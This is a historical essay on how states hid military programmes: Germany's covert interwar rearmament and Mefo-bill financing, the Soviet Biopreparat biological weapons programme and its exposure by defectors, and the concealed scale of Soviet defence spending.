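The tank school, Kama, opened near Kazan in 1929. Rheinmetall, Krupp and Daimler-Benz each supplied two heavy tanks, which they called "large tractors" and declared as agricultural machinery. The idea came from Max Ludwig, a retired general, who pointed out that tracked chassis were dual-use, so Germany could export them as farm tractors and have the tanks completed in Russia. A Rheinmetall company history records that the heavy tanks arrived in July 1929 and that a Rheinmetall supervisor died in October during a trial in a lake. The six heavy tanks and the four "light tractors" that joined them were Germany's entire tank force in 1931. The Red Army lent the school 30 tanks so that it could practise with larger formations.

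Only 30 German officers completed the course at Kama, and another 20 taught there. This small group had a large influence because several of them later ran the new tank school near Berlin or commanded armoured forces in the war. WordDisk's *Kama tank school* notes a claim that Heinz Guderian, the best-known German tank general, visited only once, on an inspection, though popular accounts often list him among those who trained there.

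Johnson argues that the work at Kama led to the Panzer I to IV, the main German tanks at the start of the Second World War. Rheinmetall's account is more modest. It says the firm followed the heavy tractors with a tank with several turrets, and that designers then abandoned that approach. The Panzer I also drew heavily on a British light tank. It is easier to show that Kama trained engineers and officers than that its prototypes became later tanks.

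The two armies also tested poison gas, first near Moscow and then at Tomka in the Volga region. The tests gave Germany no new weapon, but they were useful because they convinced German commanders that gas would not work well with fast-moving armoured forces.

There are no good figures for the total cost of the Soviet sites. War on the Rocks says that small-scale secret prototyping let Germany keep up with foreign technology at a fraction of what other countries spent. HistoryNet says that the army decided in 1932 to close the sites because it could do the same work far more cheaply at home. These claims can both be true, because building a few prototypes is cheaper than equipping an army, but building them a thousand kilometres away under false names costs extra. The army kept paying for the sites for years after the inspectors left Germany in 1927, while it still had to worry about foreign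 attachés, journalists and its own parliament.

### Captain Lohmann's accounts

The navy's secret work depended on Captain Walter Lohmann, a logistics officer who took charge of its "black" funds in early 1923. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a study based on captured naval and cabinet records, puts these funds at just under 30 million dollars. At least 25 million came from the sale of scrapped warships and submarines, and about 2.5 million from money parliament voted during the Ruhr occupation. One auditor, whom Lohmann had picked, could check the bookkeeping but had no authority to question what the money was for.

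Lohmann bought control of a bank, the Berliner Bankverein, in March 1925 and passed most of the money through it. He subsidised IvS and helped arrange the submarine in Spain. He also supported aircraft makers such as Heinkel and Dornier, and bought the company Casper to test "commercial" aircraft that resembled foreign fighters and bombers. Most of this work was competently run and useful later.

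As the fund shrank, Lohmann tried to replenish it through business ventures, but he was a very poor businessman. One company tried to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. The Berliner Bacon Company was supposed to take the British bacon market from the Danes, using refrigerated ships that could carry troops in wartime. The company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

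His most expensive mistake was Phoebus, a film company. He wanted it to make patriotic films and provide cover for spies abroad. He gave it more than 2.5 million dollars, about a twelfth of the whole secret fund, though the company was worth only about 1 million. He told his superiors about only one of the five grants. They could not supervise him closely without telling more people about the submarines, which had to be kept secret from the Allies, so his losses stayed hidden from the navy.

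After the Lohmann scandal, the cabinet set up a commission to approve secret military projects, and the navy put a regular budget officer in charge of its secret money. Illegal naval spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933 without a similar scandal. According to the outline that PHDN reproduces, the work of these years had the government's tacit approval but went on "behind the backs of the legislative bodies."

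The army took money from the ordinary budget. Ministries asked parliament for more than they needed under headings such as parts and labour, then diverted the surplus to secret programmes such as Lipetsk (Gordon, 2018, *Long Term Deception*). One hidden budget, the "blue" budget, provided 10 million Reichsmarks for airfields and other aviation facilities.

### How a Mefo bill worked

The rearmament Hitler wanted after 1933 cost more than padded budgets could cover. Hjalmar Schacht, president of the central bank (the Reichsbank), found a way to borrow much more without publishing the debt. The law allowed the Reichsbank to lend only 100 million Reichsmarks directly to the government, but the bank could buy commercial bills, which are written promises by one business to pay another on a fixed date. In 1933 four large firms, including Krupp and Siemens, founded a shell company called the Metallurgische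 Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or Mefo, with capital of 1 million Reichsmarks.

Suppose the army ordered guns from Krupp for 10 million Reichsmarks. Krupp wrote a bill that required Mefo to pay the 10 million, and Mefo accepted it. Mefo couldn't have paid, but the government secretly guaranteed the debt. Krupp then sold the bill to a bank at a discount. With three months left to run and interest at 4% a year, the discount was 10 million × 0.04 × 3/12, or 100,000 Reichsmarks, so Krupp received 9.9 million. The bank could keep the bill as an investment or sell it to the Reichsbank, which paid with newly created money. When the three months ended, the parties could extend the bill repeatedly, for up to five years.

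The difference in the accounts was this, if the government would otherwise have borrowed the money openly:

| | Open purchase with a government loan | Purchase with a Mefo bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published arms spending | Up 10 million | No change |
| Published government debt | Up 10 million | No change |
| Reichsbank's published holdings of bills | No change | Up 10 million once the Reichsbank buys the bill |
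| What the government really owes | 10 million plus interest | 10 million plus interest |

Mefo bills hid the purpose of the borrowing better than its size. Someone who followed the Reichsbank's accounts could see that it was buying many bills, but an arms bill looked like any other commercial paper. They could also have attributed the growth to the strong economic recovery.

The usual estimate is that Germany issued about 12 billion Reichsmarks in Mefo bills between 1934 and the spring of 1938. That was roughly two-fifths of its military spending in those years, but the share is uncertain because historians disagree about which roads, airfields and factories to count as military. The total excludes other short-term borrowing. In his account of the air force's finances, Gordon contrasts a published "white" budget of about 340 million Reichsmarks for 1936 with a secret "black" budget of over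 3 billion, which means the published figure left out about nine-tenths of the spending.

The bills only postponed payment. Over five years, simple interest at 4% would add 2 million Reichsmarks to the 10 million for the guns. The first bills came due in 1939, and the government met the cost largely with more borrowing and newly created money.

### Three exposures

The first big leak came from Junkers, which had lost heavily at Fili and was in dispute with the army over compensation. In early December 1926 the company gave prominent members of parliament a memorandum about its work in Russia. On 3 December the *Manchester Guardian* published its story, which covered shipments of munitions from Russia to Germany. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former chancellor, described the arrangements to the whole parliament, and the government lost a vote of confidence the next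 day.

Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, later reminded Krupp in a letter that he had released considerable public money to preserve German arms technology. War on the Rocks describes the government as largely ignorant of the army's Russian work, but that may fit the ministers of 1926 better than it fits Wirth.

The scandal had almost no effect abroad, and the Allies still withdrew the control commission a few weeks later. The German and Soviet armies kept working together, and Lipetsk expanded in 1927.

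The Lohmann affair followed in August 1927. Kurt Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, had noticed that Phoebus seemed to have official support. A former director who had resigned in disgust told him about the loans. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August, but he thought the navy was using Phoebus to promote right-wing politics. He also mentioned the Berliner Bankverein, which could have led him to most of the other projects. The cabinet pressured his newspaper, consulted party leaders to keep them quiet, and avoided a court-martial that might have revealed treaty violations. The defence minister and the head of the navy eventually resigned.

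In parliament, the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller correctly said that Lohmann was involved in building submarines in Spain. He then claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping in order to prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and the main German newspapers ignored him. The French news agency Havas carried his charges without comment. The CIA study found no sign in German records that British or French diplomats had raised the affair. It suggests that their governments probably chose to ignore the matter, though its author had no access to British or French diplomatic reports.

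Both leaks came from people with a business grievance. Front companies gave the armed forces an innocent reason to spend money, but they also brought in shareholders and directors who could lose money. The private bankers who still held shares in the Bankverein were angry about the bacon losses and, according to the CIA study, were serious security risks. A simple calculation that gives every insider the same chance of leaking would not account for such grievances.

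The third exposure came in March 1929, when a left-wing weekly, *Die Weltbühne*, published an article by Walter Kreiser about secret military aviation, including a unit hidden behind Lufthansa. Some of his information had already come up in a parliamentary committee, but in November 1931 Germany's highest court sentenced Kreiser and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser escaped to France. Ossietzky served about seven months before an amnesty, but the Nazis arrested him again in 1933. He received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 while in custody, and died in 1938.

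The Allies do not appear to have protested over the article. The trial gave foreign governments further evidence, because the court treated the information as a real secret. It was also a warning to others in Germany who might want to talk.

### From hiding to bluffing

Germany announced its air force and the return of conscription in March 1935. Later that month Hitler told visiting British ministers that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. The League of Nations condemned the rearmament in April. But on 18 June Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany to have submarines, and the first entered service eleven days later.

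Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, divided German rearmament into three phases: evasion of arms control until 1926, covert rearmament from 1927 to 1935, and then rearmament combined with bluff. In his view, Germany first hid its illegal buildup because it was too weak to survive a confrontation, and later exaggerated its strength to prevent one.

Aircraft provide the best evidence of bluff. Gordon describes transport planes painted to look as if they had bomb bays, and fighters that flew in displays before they had suitable weapons. A fast Dornier bomber impressed foreign experts, but the demonstration model was built by hand and was considerably faster than the production version. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German factories and became convinced that Germany could mass-produce superior aircraft. Within months, British officials went from underestimating German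 air power to overestimating it. The bluff also used real equipment. The Heinkel 111 airliner had a smoking lounge in the space designed for bombs, and the military version soon went into mass production.

Johnson, who worked in archives in Germany, Russia and several other countries, supports the first part of Whaley's argument, that the illegal work was real and produced experienced people and tested designs. But he also says that Western leaders "vastly underestimated" German technical ability in the late 1930s, when Whaley and Gordon find them overestimating German strength. Both claims could be true, since a British analyst could overestimate how many bombers Germany had ready for war and still underestimate its engineers.

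The sequence fits Britain better than France. A Spectator Australia review of a book by the historian R. T. Howard describes Paris as "almost hysterical" about German rearmament even before Hitler came to power. By early 1934, a year before the open bluff began, French estimates of German manpower were already far too high.

The exposures make it even harder to give deception most of the credit. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson says he was surprised by how much people at the time knew about the Soviet partnership and how little anyone did to stop it. Secrecy still had some value, because the newspaper stories revealed illegal work but not its full extent. But by 1927 Britain and France had enough information to demand an explanation, and deception alone cannot account for their failure to do so.

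## The Soviet Biopreparat programme inside the pharmaceutical industry

Germany's secret arms work leaked partly because it ran through private companies, whose managers and shareholders lost money and complained. The Soviet state owned its companies and controlled its newspapers, so such leaks were less likely. In the early 1970s it began to hide a biological weapons programme inside the industry that made the country's vaccines and antibiotics. Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the programme, grew to employ tens of thousands of people. It operated for about fifteen years before the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in 1989 and explained its purpose.

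### A civilian agency with a military customer

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of such weapons, not work on them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972 and ratified in 1975, also banned their development, production and stockpiling. It allowed work on protection against disease and attack, and gave nobody the right to inspect. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

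The Soviet leadership decided to expand the programme at almost the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the decision largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist in the Academy of Sciences, wanted money for genetic engineering, where Soviet science lagged badly because the state had suppressed genetics for decades. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the army's biological programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it useless. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would never pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. The remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg considered Ovchinnikov the decisive advocate.

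Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had given up its own programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969. In August 1972 the Americans showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, some former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet military intelligence told the leadership that the Americans had moved the work into universities and private companies, which was close to what the Soviet Union was about to do itself. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed the Soviets false reports of a secret American programme, as the historian Raymond Garthoff has described.

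Accounts disagree about when Biopreparat began, mainly because several orders set it up. Zilinskas dates a top-secret edict to 1971. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) cites a 1973 decree by the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. The formal order followed on 24 April 1974. Another edict that year promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the country a civilian reason to build laboratories and train geneticists.

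Biopreparat formally belonged to Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian administration for the microbiological industry, but the Defence Ministry paid for it, a general headed it, and the army's 15th Directorate supervised its institutes. The ministry was also the only buyer of its weapons work, and Biopreparat's staff called it "the Customer." The army also kept its own older laboratories. According to *Russia Biological Overview*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the ministry controlled the stockpile and the main peacetime production plants. Biopreparat mostly did research and development and maintained plants for use in a war.

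The Soviet Union had used civilian ministries as cover before Biopreparat. In 1958 an institute opened in Kazakhstan to study diseases of crops and livestock. It belonged to the Ministry of Agriculture, but its director held military rank and visitors had to pass three security posts. Biopreparat applied the same method to a large part of the pharmaceutical industry.

The programme was small by military standards, and its cost would have been easy to hide within Soviet arms spending. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear Blindness* that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years, an average of 100 million a year. NTI gives 100 to 200 million a year for the whole programme at its height.

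### Medicines, passports and clearances

Soviet officials called a cover story a "legend," and Biopreparat's was backed by a real industry. By 1988 Biopreparat controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. It could order fermenters, recruit microbiologists and talk to foreign companies as any pharmaceutical organisation would. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later moved to the United States and called himself Ken Alibek, was its first deputy head from 1988 to 1992 and dealt with several Western drug companies.

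Sources disagree on how much of the work was civilian. Davis, who had studied the programme for British defence intelligence, says civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes the staff as about evenly divided between new weapons and "cures and antidotes." Vaccine research may explain part of the gap, since a vaccine can protect either the public or the soldiers who handle a weapon. But the organisation supplied medicines to more than 280 million people, so some of its factories must have mainly produced medicines. Davis's figure probably fits the secret institutes better than the network as a whole.

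Officers in Biopreparat also had personal covers. Alibek was a colonel but never wore his uniform, according to *Biohazard* (1999), his memoir written with Handelman. He carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian employee and the other showing his military rank. The headquarters occupied a former vodka merchant's mansion behind a concrete wall on a Moscow side street, and its official name revealed nothing about its work. A car with American diplomatic plates once stopped outside. The passengers got out, looked at the fence for a few moments and drove away, and the staff talked about it for days.

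What employees knew depended on their clearance. According to Vladimir Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001), the Defence Ministry offered the scientist a laboratory in Leningrad in 1974, supposedly to help Soviet microbiology compete with the West. He had an unlimited budget and could recruit 400 of the best scientists. The laboratory's nominal task was to develop vaccines and protect crops, and Pasechnik realised its real purpose only after it was running. If even the director at first believed the cover story, many of his junior staff probably never learned that it was false.

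The programme was classified at a higher level than nuclear weapons, and full access required a special "F" clearance. KGB officers told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found these briefings crude, but they gave people who knew about the weapons a patriotic reason to keep quiet, which the vaccine story could no longer do.

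Even the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed could only guess how the army planned to use their work. In 1988, after thirteen years in the programme, Alibek first met officers from the unit that would load the weapons onto missiles. NTI reports that the programme's full scale was also secret from senior members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

If outsiders discovered that the work was military, the government could still call it defensive. The BWC permits defensive research, and scientists generally need the microbe itself to test a vaccine against it. Some of the work really was defensive. The Health Ministry's anti-plague institute in Almaty, for example, prepared vaccines against strains that Soviet intelligence attributed to Western armies. When Kazakh officials and independent experts visited the army's test site on an island in the Aral Sea in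 the early 1990s, the Russian military told them that it had tested only defences there. To disprove such a claim, an inspector has to find munitions, plans or quantities of agent that a defensive programme would not need.

Biopreparat also relied on mobilisation capacity, so many of its plants had no weapons for an inspector to find. In 1957 and 1958, before the agency existed, the government ordered factories at Berdsk, in Siberia, and Omutninsk, west of the Urals, that would make civilian microbiological products in peacetime and biological agents in a war. A Defence Ministry bureau kept their military sections ready. Both factories passed to Biopreparat in June 1974. When General Staff officers asked Alibek in 1988 how long it would take to prepare biological weapons for their long-range missiles, he estimated ten to fourteen days.

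### Stepnogorsk

Outsiders know more about the plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, than about any other Biopreparat plant. When the Soviet Union broke up, the plant passed to newly independent Kazakhstan, which had not built it and wanted help converting it. Local officials knew little about what had gone on there because the plant had reported directly to Moscow.

A civilian biotechnology factory called Progress was already on the site. In 1982 Biopreparat began building what it called the Scientific Experimental and Production Base behind the factory, 14 km from the town. According to Bozheyeva and colleagues, Progress supplied the base with heat, electricity and specialists, and its former deputy director oversaw construction. An outsider who noticed more deliveries or higher power use could have thought the civilian factory was growing.

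Other features were harder to explain. The base was known only by a post office box number, and few civilians could enter. Some of its staff held military rank, and many had come from army laboratories. It also had concrete bunkers, reportedly strong enough to survive a nuclear attack, with a railway line alongside. A vaccine factory has no obvious need for these. But earth and grass covered the bunkers, so they looked like small hills, and a photograph could not have shown what was inside.

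The base also did some civilian work. It developed vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines, and gave Progress a better way to make ethanol. The staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, of whom about 100 were researchers.

Western experts estimated that, once mobilised, the plant could make 300 tonnes of weapons-grade anthrax in ten months. It never went into full production, so the figure is an untested estimate of capacity, not the size of a stockpile. The plant produced only research, experimental batches and a few civilian products. Alibek and Handelman write that the programme stockpiled hundreds of tonnes of anthrax near Moscow and other Russian cities. No foreign inspector has been able to check this, because the army would have held those stocks.

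Attempts to convert the plant showed how poorly it suited the industry it had supposedly belonged to. In 1989 the Soviet government planned to make insulin there, but the country broke up first. Kazakhstan then tried to run the plant as a company, but heating, maintaining and staffing such large buildings made its products too expensive to sell. A $5.8 million joint venture with an American firm also failed. In 1997 American specialists found that the buildings did not meet international standards for making medicines and would need a large investment.

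An inspector who knew the drug business might have asked why anyone would build such a plant to make vaccines. That question would be a good test of a cover in a market economy, where a company that keeps losing money has to explain its losses. It was a much weaker test in the Soviet Union, where many factories were wasteful for innocent reasons.

The United States eventually paid to dismantle the plant. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*, three buildings were gone by September 2000, and the American defence department dismantled two former production buildings in 2006. By then the owners were making disposable syringes on the site.

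### How large was the programme?

No contemporary Soviet document on the offensive programme is open to historians, and Zilinskas writes that the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny it. The published figures come mostly from defectors, from scientists who stayed in Russia and from Western intelligence officers who questioned them. They vary a good deal:

| Source | People | Sites |
|---|---|---|
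| Alibek, in his memoir and later statements | About 32,000 in Biopreparat, over half of the whole programme | About 40 in Biopreparat |
| Anthony Rimmington, historian | 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat | At least 40 in Biopreparat, in 15 cities, by 1988 |
| NTI | 30,000 to 40,000 in Biopreparat, about 15,000 under the Defence Ministry and 10,000 under Agriculture | About 38 in Biopreparat by 1990, and at least 12 military |
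| Davis | At least 50,000, plus about 15,000 under the Defence Ministry | 52 in Biopreparat |
| Federation of American Scientists, first estimate | 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 under the Defence Ministry | 20 to 30 |
| Federation of American Scientists, second estimate | More than 40,000 | At least 47 |

The totals are closer than they appear in the table. Davis's two figures add up to at least 65,000, which is also NTI's estimate for the whole programme. Alibek's figures imply a total of less than 64,000. Much of the disagreement is about who counted as part of Biopreparat, for example whether to include people in other ministries who worked for it. Several of these estimates may go back to Alibek, so their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks.

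The number of sites depends even more on definitions. Davis's 52 include workshops, garages and places that existed only as cover. Rimmington identifies a much smaller core of five military research institutes, three pilot plants and five dual-use production plants. His total of thirteen is close to the Federation of American Scientists' "dozen major complexes". Counts of military sites differ similarly. NTI counts at least a dozen army installations, while a University of Maryland (2013) presentation of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme lists five Defence Ministry facilities, one of which probably did only defensive work.

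To stop the programme, a foreign government would have needed to find perhaps twenty important sites among a much larger number of ordinary laboratories and factories, some of which were under the same management as those sites.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. At least 77 fell ill and between 66 and 68 died. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and contact with sick animals. This was plausible, because anthrax mainly affects livestock and people do catch it in these ways. American and British analysts suspected that the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

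The two explanations implied different illnesses. Eating infected meat causes disease of the gut, handling infected animals causes disease of the skin, and inhaling spores causes disease of the lungs. But the patients and their records were in Soviet hospitals, where outside scientists couldn't examine them, so the argument went on for thirteen years. The American biologist Matthew Meselson was among the scientists who found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s.

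In 1992 Russia allowed Meselson to bring a team to the city. They interviewed survivors and victims' families and worked out where people had been when they were infected. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. The team concluded that the spores had come from the military laboratory, and few experts now dispute this.

Even a correct diagnosis in 1979 would not have exposed Biopreparat, because Compound 19 belonged to the army and the accident was evidence only of a military programme. The accident also led the Soviet Union to rely more heavily on civilian cover. The army had to curtail its anthrax work in the city, and between 1984 and 1987 it moved key specialists and equipment to Stepnogorsk.

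In 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, reportedly after a weapons test on the army's island. Soviet health authorities concealed the outbreak, and Western intelligence agencies do not seem to have known about it at the time.

### Why suspicion was not enough

American and British intelligence had suspected Soviet biological weapons work since before the BWC took effect, and they knew of several possible sites. NTI names Sverdlovsk, Aksu, Berdsk, Omutninsk, Pokrov and Zagorsk. Berdsk and Omutninsk had belonged to Biopreparat since 1974, so Western analysts already suspected some of the right sites, but they could not confirm what happened inside them or tell how many others there were.

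Aerial and satellite images could not settle this, because a plant that grows microbes for medicine looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and a reserve plant could do both in the same building. Biological research also needs far less equipment and space than a nuclear programme. Guards and fences at a laboratory were suspicious, but the Soviet Union guarded many things that Western countries did not.

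Davis puts much of the blame on Western governments. After Nixon ended the American programme, they moved or retired their specialists, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. Many officials also concluded that biological weapons must be useless, since the United States had abandoned them. Even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous." Davis had reason to favour this account, because he was one of the experts who had struggled to persuade their governments. But Western agencies plainly had misjudged the programme, which the Federation of American Scientists reports was ten times larger than American or British estimates.

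Soviet secrecy would have made the task difficult for a better-staffed intelligence service too. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy and weapons. Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the two volumes the researchers produced. Some of the planners may have been hiding what they knew, but many probably knew nothing about the biological weapons programme. Soviet deception also led American officials to overestimate the Soviet Union's chemical weapons. Like Germany in the 1930s, the Soviet Union exaggerated some of its forces while it hid others.

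Secrecy kept other countries from preparing for the weapons, but it also meant the weapons could not deter them. Zilinskas thinks that after the Soviet leadership signed the BWC, it had little choice but to keep the weapons secret, since it could not admit to having them.

### Two defectors

Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, usually dated to October, though Zilinskas gives March. He was in France on business, as the director of a civilian institute had good reason to be. He could describe both his own laboratory and the wider network, and the British and Americans learned from his account that they had badly underestimated the network.

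One such defection in fifteen years is very few for a programme of this size. If the insiders were the roughly 9,000 key scientists and engineers whom NTI counts in Biopreparat, they would have had 9,000 × 15 = 135,000 person-years in which to talk. One serious leak in that time is a rate of about 7 in a million per person per year. Grimes's lowest estimate from American scandals was about 4 in a million. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there would have been thirteen or fourteen leaks.

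This rate is a rough estimate because it is based on a single event. The staff also grew over time, so the true number of person-years was lower. If it was half as large, the rate doubles to about 15 in a million. There may also have been earlier informants whose reports are still secret or whom nobody believed. But we would expect a low rate when most employees know only part of the truth and cannot easily leave the country.

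The British and American governments did not tell the public about Pasechnik. Zilinskas noted in an earlier article that a British newspaper first named Pasechnik in 1994. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. He flatly denied that the programme existed, according to The Spectator (1993). It is unclear how much he knew or controlled. NTI reports that he tried to close the programme down but could not overcome the military and party leaders who oversaw it. The United States did publish its accusation in a 1990 report on Soviet treaty violations, and repeated it at a BWC conference the following year.

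Alibek left for the United States in 1992. As Biopreparat's former second-in-command, he had seen far more of the programme than Pasechnik had, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from his long debriefing. He also warned the Americans that Russia was continuing parts of the programme.

Some of his claims are less reliable than others. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports doubts about some of his second-hand claims, including one about a genetically engineered virus, and notes that he later worked in the biodefence business. Outside experts have also challenged his belief that the Red Army used a biological weapon near Stalingrad in 1942. He is much more reliable on Biopreparat's offices, staff and plants, which he managed himself, and Pasechnik's account supports his on the size of the programme.

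### The visits and the trilateral process

After months of pressure, the Soviet government let a joint British and American team visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Both sides kept the visit secret. The hosts denied any wrongdoing and evaded questions. The team saw large production tanks that had been thoroughly cleaned and laboratories whose equipment had been removed.

The visitors had to negotiate their access, which gave the hosts time to prepare, whereas the Allied inspectors in Germany could enter any factory as often as they wished. But the visitors knew far more than the Allied inspectors had, because Pasechnik had told them what to look for. A visitor with an inside account of the work has reason to suspect an empty room in a supposedly busy vaccine institute, which might otherwise seem innocent.

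Soviet representatives visited American sites in return, and the Soviet Union afterwards accused the United States of continuing its own offensive programme. The visits therefore convinced the Soviet side no more than Petrovsky's tour had in 1972.

Visits had not produced an admission while the Soviet Union existed. In 1992, after it had ended, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that his country had inherited an illegal programme. In April he ordered an end to all offensive work, about twenty years after the decision to expand the programme. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that began what became known as the trilateral process. Russia agreed to visits to non-military biological sites and to further measures to show that it was dismantling the programme.

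The process ended in 1996 without a finding on whether Russia had complied. The three governments could not agree on visits to military sites, and they had more urgent business with each other. NTI also questions how open the Russians were. Many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme stayed on to run Russian biodefence and the commission in charge of disarmament. In 1993 Britain and the United States had openly challenged Russia because they were confident that offensive work was continuing.

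As a result, outsiders learned most about the civilian part of the programme, which the Soviet Union had created as a cover. Foreign experts visited several Biopreparat institutes, and Western governments later funded civilian research by some of the institutes' scientists. The army's laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Davis wrote in 1999 that their capabilities were still largely unknown, and Zilinskas found them just as secret in 2016.

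### Russia's compliance today

Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. Since Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, its official position has been the old fallback explanation that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the BWC allows. It maintains this despite the evidence from Stepnogorsk and from the programme's own scientists.

The US government believes that Russia still has an offensive programme. It first said so explicitly in its annual arms control report of April 2021, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention*. The US State Department (2025) reviewed Russia's record under the BWC again in April 2025, and the Washington Times (2025) summarised its report as warning that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns about their adherence to the treaty. That is milder than an accusation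 of violating it, but because it is a newspaper's summary covering three countries at once, it doesn't necessarily mean that the department had softened its view of Russia.

Outsiders can do little to check the American assessment, which rests largely on secret intelligence. Zilinskas thought in 2016 that Russia might be starting a new programme. He pointed to the closed military institutes and to a 2012 essay in which Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the technologies of the future, but conceded that outsiders could not know whether the institutes had developed new weapons since the early 1990s. His evidence shows that Russia has the means and perhaps the interest, but not that a programme exists.

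Russia makes similar accusations against Western countries. The Swedish research institute SIPRI calls Russia's claims about Western "biolabs" a long-standing disinformation campaign. In May 2026 the Russian ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says that Germany strengthened such suspicions in 2026 by failing to submit its annual report on biological activities for the first time in forty years. A missing report is very weak evidence of a weapons programme, but the BWC still has no inspectors to check.

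## The hidden scale of the Soviet defence economy

Biopreparat hid the purpose of particular laboratories and plants, but Western governments knew where the main Soviet tank, aircraft and missile factories were. From the 1960s, they could also use satellites to count many of the weapons those factories supplied. However, they did not know what share of the country's output went to the armed forces. For 1980, outside estimates ranged from about 8% to 17%, while the official budget implied less than 3%.

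### Tractor plants and television sets

The Soviet Union began preparing civilian industry for war during its first five-year plans. The historian Lennart Samuelson used Soviet archives to trace how army planners tried to shape new factories so that the plants could switch to making weapons. In January 1930 Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a senior commander, proposed a wartime force of 50,000 tanks, which the country could have built only by using its tractor and car factories. Stalin dismissed the plan at first, but apologised to Tukhachevsky in 1932.

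Collective farms needed tractors, so the new plants had a genuine civilian purpose and needed no cover story. The plant at Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, made tracked tractors from 1933 and finished its first heavy tank around the end of 1940. It built tanks in large numbers only after workers and machinery arrived from Leningrad and Kharkov in 1941, so converting it took longer than one might expect from the similarity between tractors and tanks. Soviet nitrogen plants, like Germany's, could supply either farms or explosives factories.

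Arms factories also made civilian goods. By the 1980s the defence ministries produced nearly all the country's television sets and radios, and the tank factory at Nizhny Tagil was also a major maker of railway wagons. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, said in 1971 that 42% of the defence industry's output was for civilian use. An analyst who knew a factory's size, workforce and ministry still could not tell how much of its work was military.

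### A defence budget without the weapons

The Soviet government published a single figure for defence spending each year. Through the 1970s and early 1980s, that figure stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles while the economy grew, so defence's official share of the economy was tiny and falling. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison 2003) calls this "a transparent lie."

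Soviet defence budgets were mostly truthful in the 1920s, but from 1931 the government published false ones to influence the disarmament talks in Geneva. For 1934 it announced 1,665 million roubles when the true estimate was 5,800 million, according to Davies and Harrison (1997). It returned to fairly truthful figures in 1936 but began falsifying them again some time before 1960, also with arms control in mind.

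Yuri Masliukov, a former head of the government's military-industrial commission, and Evgenii Glubokov, a former member, explained the later method in 1999. They said the budget listed weapons purchases and military research under spending on the national economy. The defence line therefore covered little more than the running costs of the armed forces.

Hardly anyone knew the real total. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote that only two or three people had access to the data, and that even Politburo members could not see them. Masliukov and Glubokov recalled that officials could not send such figures to a typing pool and passed the documents from hand to hand. Even at the highest leak rate Grimes estimated, a secret known to four people would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year. The thousands of workers in an arms factory could have revealed what it made, but not the total.

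### From a count of tanks to a share of output

The CIA discarded the official figures and made its own estimate with what it called the building-block method. Analysts counted Soviet soldiers, weapons and units, worked out what each would have cost in the United States, and added up the results. To convert dollars to roubles, they used Soviet prices where they knew them, and elsewhere multiplied the dollar cost by an estimated ratio of roubles to dollars. Finally, they divided the rouble total by their estimate of Soviet gross national product (GNP), the value of all the final goods and services the country produced in a year.

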